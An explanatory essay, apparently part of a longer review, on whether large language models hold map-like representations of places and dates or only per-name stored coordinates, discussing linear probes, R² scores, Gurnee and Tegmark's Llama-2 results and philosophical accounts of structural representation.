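# Maps or stored coordinates: how language models encode where places are and when things happened

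## What probes found and what is in dispute

Large language models are computer programs trained on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. Researchers have found that when a model processes the name of a city, they can use a very simple formula to extract the city's location from the numbers the model computes. They can extract the dates of people, books and news events in the same way. These findings are fairly secure, but their interpretation is disputed. One view is that the model has built something like a map and a timeline, and uses them. Another is that it has only attached information to each name separately, and a map appears only when a researcher plots the results.

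### From "Paris" to a latitude and a longitude

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector has 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. A short, famous name such as "Paris" may be a single token, but most names are split into several. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran tens of thousands of names of places and historical figures through Pythia, a family of openly available models, and 97 per cent of them came out as more than one token, with a median of three.

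The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in the largest version of GPT-3. Lee and Trott, in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, describe two steps inside each layer. An attention step copies information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward step then works on each vector by itself. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation. Activations depend on context. "Paris" starts with the same vector after "the mayor of" as after "Homer's prince", but the layers change it differently in each case. For a name of several tokens, researchers usually take the activation of the last token, because the attention steps can copy information into it from the earlier ones.

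The activation for the last token of "Paris", at a layer near the middle of the model, is a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe estimates latitude by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. It estimates longitude the same way, with a different set of weights and a different constant. In an invented example with only three numbers, suppose the activation is (2, −1, 3), the latitude weights are 10, 4 and 8, and the constant is 9. The latitude estimate is then 20 − 4 + 24 + 9 = 49 degrees north. With longitude weights of 1, 5 and 2 and a constant of −1, the longitude estimate is 2 − 5 + 6 − 1 = 2 degrees east. Both are close to Paris's actual position of 48.9 north and 2.4 east.

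The weights stay the same for every place, and only the activation changes from name to name. The researcher uses a standard fitting procedure to find weights that keep the squared errors small across many names with known coordinates, then judges the probe by how well it predicts coordinates for names left out of the fitting. The probe is separate from the language model and does not change how the model runs.

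R² is the usual score for a probe. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the mean)

For three places at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, guessing the mean, 30, gives errors of 20, 0 and 20, whose squares add up to 800. A probe that predicts 14, 30 and 46 has errors of 4, 0 and 4, whose squares add up to 32, so R² is 1 − 32/800 = 0.96. R² also depends on how spread out the places are. For three towns at latitudes 47, 49 and 51, errors of the same size would give 1 − 32/8 = −3, far worse than guessing the mean. A probe can therefore have a high R² over the whole world and still predict locations within a single country poorly.

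In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Meta's Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes recovered coordinates and dates for names that were not used to fit them. They worked better on larger models, and nonlinear probes were only slightly better than linear ones.

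The effect also appears in models other than Llama-2. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) studied commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and don't expose their inner layers. They drew an axis in the space of output vectors from a few early examples to a few late ones, ranked the remaining texts along it, and recovered a meaningful chronological order. An axis built from geographical examples did the same for places. It is less clear how surprising these results are. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, points out that much older and simpler word vectors already encoded geographic relationships, such as that between a country and its capital.

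### A gazetteer and a map

Take a gazetteer, an index of places with their coordinates, and three of its entries:

| Place | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 48.9° N | 2.4° E |
| Berlin | 52.5° N | 13.4° E |
| Warsaw | 52.2° N | 21.0° E |

A reader can work out from the coordinates in the table that Berlin lies roughly between Paris and Warsaw. The standard formula for distances on a sphere puts Berlin about 877 km from Paris and 517 km from Warsaw, and Paris about 1,367 km from Warsaw, so going through Berlin adds less than 30 km to the journey. On a drawn map, a reader can see this without calculating, because the three dots lie roughly in a row with Berlin in the middle. Similarly, a reader has to compare the years in a list to find that Dante died after Cleopatra and before Carl Sagan, but can see the order on a timeline.

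*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines two terms that are useful in this dispute. Two representations are informationally equivalent if everything that can be inferred from one can also be inferred from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of x and y coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a smooth curve or a sudden jump is easy to see on the graph and hard to spot in the table.

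But this ease depends on how the map is read. Larkin and Simon count the procedures that operate on the data as part of the representation. In their chess example, an expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. By the same reasoning, a table of coordinates with a fast routine for comparing its rows would do much of what a map does, while a map used only to look up one dot at a time would function as a gazetteer.

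Lee and Trott introduce vectors with a list of city coordinates and remark that one can tell New York is close to Washington because the numbers are close. In that example, the reader compares the numbers. In a language model, some later layer would have to compare them, and a successful probe is no evidence that any layer does. The best-known picture in this literature, a world map made of dots from Llama-2, has the same limitation. Each dot marks the location the probe outputs for one place name, and anyone who plots an accurate gazetteer will get a similar map.

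Suppose a user asks a model whether Berlin lies between Paris and Warsaw, and the model has an activation for each of the three names. The activations work as a map if later processing uses them together and the answer depends on their relative positions. Shifting Berlin's activation towards Madrid's should then change the answer from "yes" to "no". The activations work as a gazetteer if each city's latitude can be retrieved from its own activation but the answer about Berlin comes from somewhere else, such as sentences memorized in training about the railway from Paris to Warsaw. The probe scores equally well in both cases.

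A probe might score well even if the activations held much less information. If the activation for "Paris" encoded only membership of France, a probe could learn from its examples where France is and place every French name near the middle of the country. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. They set out to extract "an actual map of the world" and take their findings as evidence that models learn coherent representations rather than a mere collection of statistics. But they grant that recovering a coordinate does not show that the model uses it, and that their tests do not fully rule out a hierarchy of membership labels. Barenholtz reports that a large share of the same coordinates and dates can be recovered from static word vectors, which record what words occur near a name and involve no processing of context. He concludes that decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation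 of place from word associations, but he does not claim that language models have no inner model of the world.

The word "map" can be confusing here. The Quanta article compares a language model's vectors to coordinates on a map where "dog" lies nearer to "cat" than to "chair", and adds that these coordinates refer only to each other, not to any territory. Every language model has a map in that loose sense. The geographical claim is much more specific. It is that along some of the thousands of directions in which activations can differ, Paris, Berlin and Warsaw are arranged as they are on the ground, and that the model uses this arrangement.

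Experiments can test this question more directly in a language model than in a person, because a researcher can record every activation, overwrite one of them and run the same prompt again. In the 1970s, psychologists debated whether people have image-like mental representations, and their evidence was mostly people's answers and how long they took to give them. John Anderson argued in 1978 that no operational test can tell an inner picture from an inner set of sentences. This was a serious objection in psychology, but it has less force for language models. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) recounts how Simon's distinction grew out of that debate.

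That kind of access matters if Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, is right that a representation's format depends on how its users access and manipulate the marks, and on how changing one part affects the content of the whole. On her view, neither the information in a representation nor its physical marks settle its format. Camp writes about physical maps and leaves minds aside, and Larkin and Simon discuss only external representations, so applying either account to the inside of a language model extends it. The extension seems reasonable, since a model's later layers use its earlier activations much as a reader uses a page.

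### What turns on the answer

Whether a model works from positions matters most for relations that no text states. Forty thousand places form about 800 million pairs and more than ten trillion groups of three, and for each group one could ask which place lies between the other two. Writers have recorded only a small fraction of these relations. A model that had to remember each one separately would know the distance from Paris to Berlin but not the distance between two small towns that no text mentions together. A model that worked from positions would need only two numbers per place and could calculate the relations from them, including those nobody has written down.

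In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) tested, in effect, whether a model can place Rome correctly given the positions of Paris and Berlin. They wanted to study the overall geometry, not just local relations, for which correct answers are easy to collect. The models encoded limited geographic information, though larger ones encoded more. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that size explains the limit, since the largest of those models had 345 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and their own largest had 70 billion.

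Correct answers do not settle the issue, because a model may have memorised them. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on descriptions of homes near a beach. The model may only be repeating its training data if it produces "a short walk from the beach" for one of those homes, but it has generalised if it produces something equally fitting for a nearby district that was left out of training.

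They then trained several models on descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, giving the locations in different formats. Coordinates typed as text worked best for recalling the training locations. For districts left out of training, a continuous numerical encoding fed directly into the model produced better descriptions than typed coordinates did. These models had special training and input, so the result is little evidence of how Llama-2 processes the name "Paris". It does show that the best format for recall may not be the best for generalisation, even when the formats specify the same locations.

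A map also lets one set of stored positions answer questions about distance, direction, betweenness and the nearest neighbour. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) notes that the cognitive maps of animals likewise support several kinds of spatial computation from a shared basis, and reports more fragmented representations in language models. Changing activations in the middle layers shifted the models' answers, so the models were using the spatial information there. But the features behind reasoning about relations, orientation and coordinates overlapped very little. A model might therefore use positional information without having a general-purpose map.

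The difference also matters for correcting a model. If the model computes its answers from stored positions and one town's position is wrong, its answers about where that town is should all be wrong, and correcting that position should fix them all. If it stores each relation separately, correcting the town's distance to Berlin won't correct its distance to Warsaw.

The tests that could decide between these possibilities have a natural order, because each makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The first step is to fit a probe, since there is little to explain if positions can't be recovered at all. The next is to subtract the part of the probe's score that word statistics or a country label alone would produce. If some of the score remains, the third step is to measure whether distances among the activations match distances on the ground. The fourth is to check whether the model's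 answers could all belong to a single layout. Even perfectly consistent answers might come from something other than the recovered positions, so the fifth step is to change a stored position while the model runs and see which answers change with it. A harder test is to add a new place and see which of its relations to familiar places the model can infer without being told. Only after these tests is it worth asking whether the structure represents the world or the text about it.

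## Stating the hypotheses so that they predict different things

When people call a language model's activations a map, they usually mean that the activations share a structure with the world. In its exact sense, this claim is true of every model from which a linear probe can recover coordinates, including models that work like a gazetteer. So the dispute must be about something more than shared structure, and the hypotheses must state what that is before any test can tell them apart.

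### Isomorphism and homomorphism

A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of the same kind, as on a city map, where distance on paper corresponds to distance on the ground. They can also be of different kinds. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, count the metal strip in a thermostat as an example, since its curvature increases with the temperature of the room.

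Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, distinguishes two kinds of correspondence. An isomorphism pairs states and things one to one with nothing left over, and a relation holds among the things exactly when its counterpart holds among the states. A homomorphism also preserves relations, but several things may share one state. Suppose a model has separate states for Paris, Lyon and Berlin, lined up in order of longitude. This is an isomorphism for the relation "farther east than". If Paris and Lyon instead share one state meaning "France", the pairing still preserves the relation "lies in a country farther east than", but it loses the fact that Lyon is east of Paris. The group-label hypothesis allows only this coarser kind of correspondence.

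Philosophers have a further reason to prefer the looser notion, homomorphism. Nelson Goodman objected in 1968 that resemblance is symmetric but representation is not. If a map resembles Madrid, then Madrid resembles the map, but Madrid does not represent the map. A homomorphism need not be symmetric, and it allows a representation to leave things out, as all maps do.

### A correspondence for free

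Let a and b be the activations for two places, A and B. Write W for the probe's weights, with one row for longitude and one for latitude, and c for its two constants. The probe's estimate for A is Wa + c. If the probe is exactly right about both places, then

Wa + c = position of A
Wb + c = position of B

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

W(a − b) = position of A − position of B

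The constants cancel, so the length of W(a − b), called the probe distance, equals the coordinate distance between A and B for every pair of places. The pairing of activations with places therefore preserves distance, and it is an isomorphism provided no two places have the same coordinates. It also preserves direction and betweenness, because coordinates determine them. All of this follows from the success of the probe alone.

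Four cities show how little it requires of the activations. The table below lists their coordinates in rounded degrees, with west as negative, and an invented four-number activation for each city.

| City | Longitude | Latitude | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 49 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Berlin | 13 | 52 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Warsaw | 21 | 52 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Madrid | −4 | 40 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

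These activations are only row numbers. By ordinary distance, any two of them are equally far apart (about 1.4), so they contain no information about the geography of Europe. With longitude weights of 2, 13, 21 and −4 and latitude weights of 49, 52, 52 and 40, the probe gives exactly the right coordinates for all four cities. For Paris and Berlin, a − b is (1, −1, 0, 0), and the weights turn it into (−11, −3), which has length √130, or 11.4 degrees. Berlin comes out 8 degrees from Warsaw, and Paris 19.2 degrees from Warsaw, so Berlin lies almost on the straight line between them. Madrid and Warsaw are 27.7 degrees apart. (Degrees are a crude measure of distance, since a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles, but the probe's distances still match those between the cities' coordinates exactly.) All the geography is in the weights, which the researcher chose.

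If each city had its own slot in the activation, a probe fitted on four cities could not locate a fifth, such as Lisbon, because the data for the first four would give no basis for weighting Lisbon's slot. Probes of real models are good at locating places they were not fitted on. Researchers have also fitted them to tens of thousands of places, while an activation has only several thousand entries, too few to give each place its own slot. So the activations in real models are not arbitrary row numbers.

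The activations could still be gazetteer entries. Suppose the activation for Paris begins with 2 and 49, its longitude and latitude, followed by numbers about other things, and every other city follows the same plan. The probe then only has to copy the first two numbers, so it gets Lisbon right without having seen it, and probe distance again matches coordinate distance for every pair. But this is a lookup table, and no part of it compares one entry with another. Predicting unseen names rules out arbitrary codes, but it doesn't distinguish stored coordinates from a map.

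The result also holds approximately when the probe makes mistakes. If it places Berlin 3 degrees from its true position and Warsaw 2 degrees from its own, the distance between them can be wrong by at most 5 degrees. So when a probe scores well, a match between its output distances and real distances is not a separate finding.

This affects how to count evidence in the wider debate. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat carrying information about the world and having a structure isomorphic to it as two separate conditions on representation, and argue that language models meet both. When the evidence is a linear probe, meeting the first condition also meets the second. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes more independent evidence from work by Abdou and colleagues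 on colour words, in which similarities among a model's activations matched similarities among the colours to a modest but statistically significant degree. A direct comparison like this can fail where a probe succeeds, as it would for the four row numbers above, which are all equally far apart.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this point in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, calls this thesis Russell's structural realism. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that any collection of things can be organised to have any structure, provided there are enough of them.

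We can give four pebbles the structure of the four cities by pairing each pebble with a city and calling two pebbles "11.4 apart" whenever their cities are, wherever the pebbles lie. This would work with any four objects, so we claim almost nothing about the pebbles when we claim that some relation or other gives them this structure. Williams cites Newman as an early source of this worry, which has since come up in several debates. Morgan gives a more recent example, in which a map of the New York subway may match the connections among some group of neurons in the reader's brain but doesn't represent those neurons.

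Newman's objection applies fully to the row-number activations. Different weights would fit a map with Paris in Peru and Berlin in Kenya just as exactly. The objection is weaker against real probes, because the relation they define must take a simple linear form and the same weights must work for names that weren't used to train the probe. I don't think Newman's objection makes Gurnee and Tegmark's result trivial.

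But part of the objection still holds, because an outsider can define a relation among a system's states that makes no difference to the system. Newman pressed Russell to say which relations count as the real ones. For a neural network, a reasonable answer is the relations that later computation responds to. Philosophers say that a system exploits a correspondence when it uses the correspondence in a way that explains why it succeeds at a task. Williams accepts that the activations Gurnee and Tegmark studied correspond to the order of events, but denies that this alone makes them a representation of that order. The derivation above supports both claims.

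### What more a map might need

Several older accounts of representation require more than a correspondence that somebody can define. Each adds a different requirement and suggests a different test.

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar American states are in shape, first from the names alone and then from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgements agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman concluded that a mental representation of Colorado need not be shaped like Colorado, as long as the relations among the representations parallel the relations among the shapes. They called this a second-order isomorphism. Their evidence came from people's own comparisons, so the relations they measured were ones people could use. The equivalent evidence for a language model would be its answers about pairs of places, not distances that a researcher calculates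 from a probe.

In 1978 the psychologist Stephen Palmer tried to state what anyone who claims to have found a representation must specify. The University of Sussex's *Approaches to Cognitive Science* lists his five items: the represented world, the representing world, the aspects of the represented world that are modelled, the aspects of the representing world that model them, and the correspondences between the two worlds. Four of these are easy to specify for a language model. The represented world is a set of places, the representing world is a set of activations, the modelled aspects are distance and direction, and each name corresponds to its own activation. The dispute is over the remaining item, which relation among the activations models distance and direction.

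Palmer also distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic representation. A representation is intrinsic when the relation it uses has, by its own nature, the same constraints as the relation it represents. If the lengths of lines represent people's heights, you can't draw A longer than B, B longer than C and C longer than A, just as no three people can have heights ordered that way. Arrows between names that mean "taller than" are extrinsic, because they can form a circle unless a rule imposed from outside forbids it.

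Memory for separate facts is extrinsic in this sense. It could contain the true distances from Paris to Berlin (877 km) and from Berlin to Warsaw (517 km) alongside a false distance of 2,000 km from Paris to Warsaw. No three places can be arranged that way, because the route through Berlin is only 1,394 km. A list of facts can still include all three distances, whereas distances calculated from three positions cannot conflict in this way. Palmer's distinction therefore separates the pairwise hypothesis from the map hypothesis, and an experimenter can test between them by looking for impossible combinations among a model's answers. The distinction does little to separate the map and attribute hypotheses, because latitudes stored as amounts along one direction already have a fixed order, whether or not the model ever compares two of them.

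Someone who marks a new town on a map, using only its distances from three towns already there, also fixes its distance from every other town on the map without having to infer it. Atsushi Shimojima, who studies reasoning with diagrams, calls this a free ride. Three sentences giving the same distances would state only those three. But a diagram can't stay vague. Someone who knows only that a village is 20 km from Warsaw can write that down, but to draw the village they have to choose a direction. A model that works from positions might therefore encode relations it has no evidence for, and an experimenter could look for those as well as for correct inferences.

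In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, Swoyer (1991) emphasizes what the user does with a representation. He argues that shared structure matters because it lets us draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning directly about its representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* makes this a condition that any acceptable theory of scientific representation must meet, and gives the example of a doctor learning about a patient's bones from an X-ray. On this account, a structure is no use as a surrogate if no process reasons with it, however closely it matches what it depicts. Swoyer's condition leads most directly to an intervention, because if a model reasons with its stored positions, changing one should change its conclusions.

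The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that thought could have the format of a map. A map combines its parts by placing them in a shared space, rather than by grammar as a sentence does. Moving one mark therefore changes its relations to all the others at once, whereas rewriting one sentence in a list leaves the other sentences as they were. In 2009 the philosopher Michael Rescorla distinguished two senses of "cognitive map". In the loose sense, it is any mental representation of the geometry of one's surroundings. In the strict sense, it is one that works by the same mechanisms as a paper map. One such mechanism is the use of blank space to show absence. If a map marks towns, an empty patch on it means there is no town there, but a writer who doesn't mention a town has not denied that it exists.

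It would be surprising if a language model had a map in Rescorla's strict sense. A paper map shows all its towns at once, so a missing town means something, but a model computes activations only for what is in its input. When it processes a question about Berlin, Paris and Warsaw, the absence of Prague from its activations means nothing, because what it knows about Prague is in its weights. The map hypothesis makes the weaker claim that when the model has activations for several places, later processing uses the relations among them. A question about the nearest neighbour therefore tests something different from a question about betweenness, since the neighbour's name is normally missing from the question and the model has to retrieve it.

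### Are gauges already maps?

Some philosophers deny that structural representation is a distinct kind of thing. They start from indicators, states that reliably occur with some condition. A standard example is the cell in a frog's visual system that fires when a fly passes and makes the tongue snap. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that structural representations are truly representations, whereas indicators are only triggers.

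Morgan replies that many indicators come in degrees. For example, fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies in proportion to temperature. Relations among such a neuron's possible states therefore mirror relations among temperatures, which is a homomorphism. He adds that if use makes a structure a representation, indicators have uses too. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, likewise argues that structural representations are just analog representations, with thermometers as a simple, one-dimensional case.

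Nirshberg and Shapiro extend the argument to indicators that are only on or off. They imagine a spring that lengthens by a centimetre for each whole gram hung from it, but not for fractions of a gram. Its length still corresponds to weight, though coarsely. A second spring lengthens once every two grams, another once every four, and so on, until the last spring lengthens only once, at 100 kg, and is therefore a switch. They see no point in the series at which the correspondence stops, and conclude that an indicator is the limiting case of a structural representation.

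If this is right, "Does the model have a structural representation of space?" is a poor question for an experiment, because the answer is yes under both the attribute hypothesis and the group-label hypothesis. Under the attribute hypothesis, latitude is an amount along some direction in the activations, which makes it a graded indicator like the height of the column in a thermometer. The group-label hypothesis also implies a structure, but a coarser one.

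Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend the distinction in *Structural representations* (2017), saying that in a true structural representation the similarity is the "fuel of success". Nirshberg and Shapiro report that the argument uses an imaginary thermostat whose strip takes a different shape at every temperature, but in no sensible order. Its shape at 33 degrees is more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34. An engineer could still wire each shape to the correct furnace setting, and the thermostat would keep the room comfortable even though resemblance among the shapes plays no part in its success.

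Nirshberg and Shapiro answer with an example of sixteen cells in a four-by-four sheet. The middle four are on and the rest are off, so the sheet depicts a square. If the same cells are arranged in a single row, each labelled with its x and y values, the row doesn't look like a square, but a process that uses the labels can recover the square from it. They infer that a resemblance can be hidden until we know how the system reads its states, and that the scrambled thermostat may contain a hidden one too.

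I find the row of cells convincing and the extension to the thermostat less so. The row depicts a square because a process combines the labels of different cells, whereas the engineer's wiring handles each shape by itself and never compares two. Nirshberg and Shapiro accept much the same point about vervet monkeys, an example they take from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Vervets have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could rank the calls by how high up each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't use that ranking. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree with Shea that the calls together are therefore not a structural representation, though they think each call is one by itself.

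So both sides can accept a distinction between using states one at a time and using the relations across them. That distinction is enough for the dispute about language models, whether or not "structural representation" names a separate kind of representation. Under the attribute hypothesis, the model reads the latitude of Paris from the activations for Paris alone. Under the map hypothesis, its answer depends on the difference between the activations for Paris and those for Berlin.

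### Stored coordinates and a calculator

This distinction is hardest to apply to a system that stores two numbers for each place and answers each question about distance by looking up two entries and applying the formula. Such a system behaves like someone with a map, even though its storage is a gazetteer.

The whole system would count as a map under most of the accounts above. It reasons from its stored positions to conclusions about places, as Swoyer requires. Changing one entry changes every distance calculated from it, which was Camp's mark of a map. Its distances can't conflict the way separate facts can. Larkin and Simon's view that procedures belong to the representation also supports this conclusion.

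The free ride is the only reason for doubt, since the system has to calculate what a reader of a paper map can see. This reason carries little weight inside a language model, which can't see a layout and must compute any relation between two activations, whether that takes one subtraction or many steps over several layers. A map then differs from a gazetteer with a fast calculator only in how much computation is needed, and no particular amount marks a boundary.

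The borderline system is best classified by where it calculates the relation between two places. If the model's layers calculate it from the activations of the two places, the system falls under the map hypothesis. This classification loses very little, because such a system has all the practical benefits of a map.

The attribute hypothesis covers a model that works out distances in writing. Such a model could recall that Paris is at 48.9 north and 2.4 east, write this down, do the same for Berlin, and then calculate the distance in the text. It would read each stored position separately and compare the two only as written numerals. Its answers could still be perfectly consistent, and they would still change if a researcher changed one of the stored positions. An experimenter can guard against this by requiring an immediate answer with no written working. Results from models that reason at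 length before they reply need careful interpretation for the same reason.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the attribute hypothesis in its plain form, in which the model reads coordinates one place at a time and uses some other source to answer questions about relations. For dates, "century" replaces "country", and order in time replaces distance and direction.

The pairwise hypothesis makes no firm prediction about probes, because a model that has only memorised which places go together might still have similar activations for neighbouring places, and a probe could pick that up. In the second test, a probe that does no better than word statistics is poor evidence for a map, but it doesn't count against one, because a model could have learned its positions from word statistics and then used them as a map. The consistency test is informative only when the model makes mistakes,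 because true answers always fit a single layout, and a model that had memorised every distance correctly would pass. If the model works from positions, a misplaced town should be wrong in the same direction in every answer, while errors in separately memorised facts should conflict.

| Test | Map | Attribute | Group-label | Pairwise | What the test cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a probe and try it on new names | Accurate within countries as well as between them | Same as map | Good score worldwide, poor within countries | No firm prediction | Map from attribute |
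| Subtract what word statistics and labels explain | Accuracy remains after subtracting labels | Same as map | Nothing remains after subtracting labels | No firm prediction | Map from attribute |
| Measure distance and betweenness among activations | Match the ground along the directions the model uses | Match the ground along the directions the probe finds | Match between countries only | No match needed | Map from attribute |
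| Check whether answers fit one layout | They fit, mistakes included | Answers about relations may disagree with the stored coordinates | They fit at the scale of countries only | Mistakes conflict, and are commoner for pairs that texts seldom mention | Map from pairwise, if all answers are true; map from written calculation |
| Change one stored position | Distance, direction and betweenness all shift together | Only the place's own coordinates change | Answers change only if the country does | Answers about relations stay the same | Map from written calculation |
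| Add a new place | Relations nobody stated follow from a few that somebody did | The model can repeat the new coordinates but infers no relations | Only relations that follow from the country | Only the relations somebody stated | Map from written calculation |

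## Fitting a probe and reading its scores

A probe's score depends on how the researcher compiles a list of names, chooses which activation will stand for each name, fits the weights and holds some names back for testing. A careless choice can make the score greatly overstate or understate how much geography the model encodes. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their choices in enough detail to follow each one, and several later studies reuse their lists.

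### Names, tokens and layers

| List | Names | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's It |
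| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj |

An obscure name is a poor test, because a model that never learned about a place cannot locate it. "Language Models Represent Space and Time" therefore leaves out world places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, and aims to keep only the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. The data came from English Wikipedia, so the world list leans towards English-speaking countries. It also has far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than anywhere else, so a probe could learn to place stations there.

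Some place names contain clues to their location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", where the last token is part of the state's name. The researchers rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". This moves the clue away from the token they probed but doesn't remove it, because the attention steps can copy information from "Iowa" into "County".

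They ran every name through the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and saved the activation of the name's last token at each layer. They used the last token because a token's activation can't include information from later tokens. In "Los Angeles", for example, the activation of "Los" doesn't reflect the word "Angeles".

Probe accuracy rose steadily from the earliest layers through the first half of each model, then levelled off. This fits other research that traces the recall of facts to the early and middle layers. The main scores come from a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model. Using the same depth for every list avoids the common practice of trying dozens of layers and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test names, which inflates results.

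The text before the name can change the score too. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves the location whenever it processes the name. But putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy more than the authors expected, and writing the name in capitals reduced it somewhat less. For headlines, the authors got better results by adding a full stop and probing that instead, perhaps because the model summarizes the sentence there. A low score may therefore come from an unsuitable prompt or token, even if the model has the information.

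### Ridge regression and memorisation

Let A be a table of activations with one row for each name, and Y a table of the known coordinates. W holds the probe's weights, with one column for latitude and one for longitude. Ridge regression finds the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here ‖Y − AW‖² is the sum of the squared errors, and λ‖W‖² is a penalty on large weights, with λ controlling how severe it is. The solution is

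W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is a square table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The probe needs a penalty because it has so many weights, from 4,096 per coordinate in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. If there were fewer names than weights, an unpenalised probe could usually fit any coordinates perfectly, even ones shuffled among the names.

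A simple case shows how the penalty discourages this. Suppose one entry in the activations is 1 for a single training name and 0 for all the others, and that this place lies 10 degrees north of the average. Without a penalty, the probe would give the entry a weight of 10, which fits that place exactly and is useless for any other. Suppose another entry is 1 for a thousand different names, all of them also 10 degrees north of the average. With λ = 9, the weights become

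entry shared by one name: 10 / (1 + 9) = 1
entry shared by a thousand names: 10,000 / (1,000 + 9) ≈ 9.9

The penalty shrinks a weight almost to zero if it helps predict only one name, but barely changes one that helps predict a thousand. The penalty's strength, λ, was chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts the place or date of each training name from all the others and keeps the value of λ that gives the smallest errors.

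A penalty reduces memorisation but cannot rule it out, so the score has to come from names outside the training set. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) reused the world list and reserved 20 per cent of the names for testing, as the original study did. That leaves about 31,700 places for fitting, fewer than four for each weight in the largest model's latitude probe.

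Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can leak information. A probe trained on one building on a New York campus can predict where the others are because their names share words. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all the buildings of one complex, and all the works of one creator, on the same side of the split. They didn't group the world places this way, so the training and test sets can both include names that begin with "Iowa's".

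### What the scores mean

The table gives R² on the test names for the smallest and largest models. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which can learn curves and combinations that a weighted sum cannot.

| List | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
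| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

These R² scores are easier to judge when converted to errors. The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the true values are spread. For the world list, R² is 0.911, so the typical error is √0.089, or about 0.30 standard deviations. If the longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, that would be about 21 degrees, more than the gap in longitude between Paris and Warsaw. A probe with this score could therefore still put many places in the wrong country.

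If the headlines were spread evenly over the period, their dates would have a standard deviation of about three years, so an R² of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half. For New York City, an R² of 0.359 means that the typical error is still 80 per cent of what one would get by placing every location at the average position. The 70B model did much better there than the smaller ones, and the paper suggests that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed models of individual cities, but a score this low is a weak basis for that forecast.

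The nonlinear probe gained only 0.015 on the world list and did worse on New York City. With the 7B model, the score dropped from 0.564 to 0.467 on headlines, probably because a more flexible probe overfits more easily. So a weighted sum recovers nearly everything the nonlinear probe can find. This matters for the map hypothesis because a model's own layers also take weighted sums of the activations they receive, so later layers could easily use coordinates in this form.

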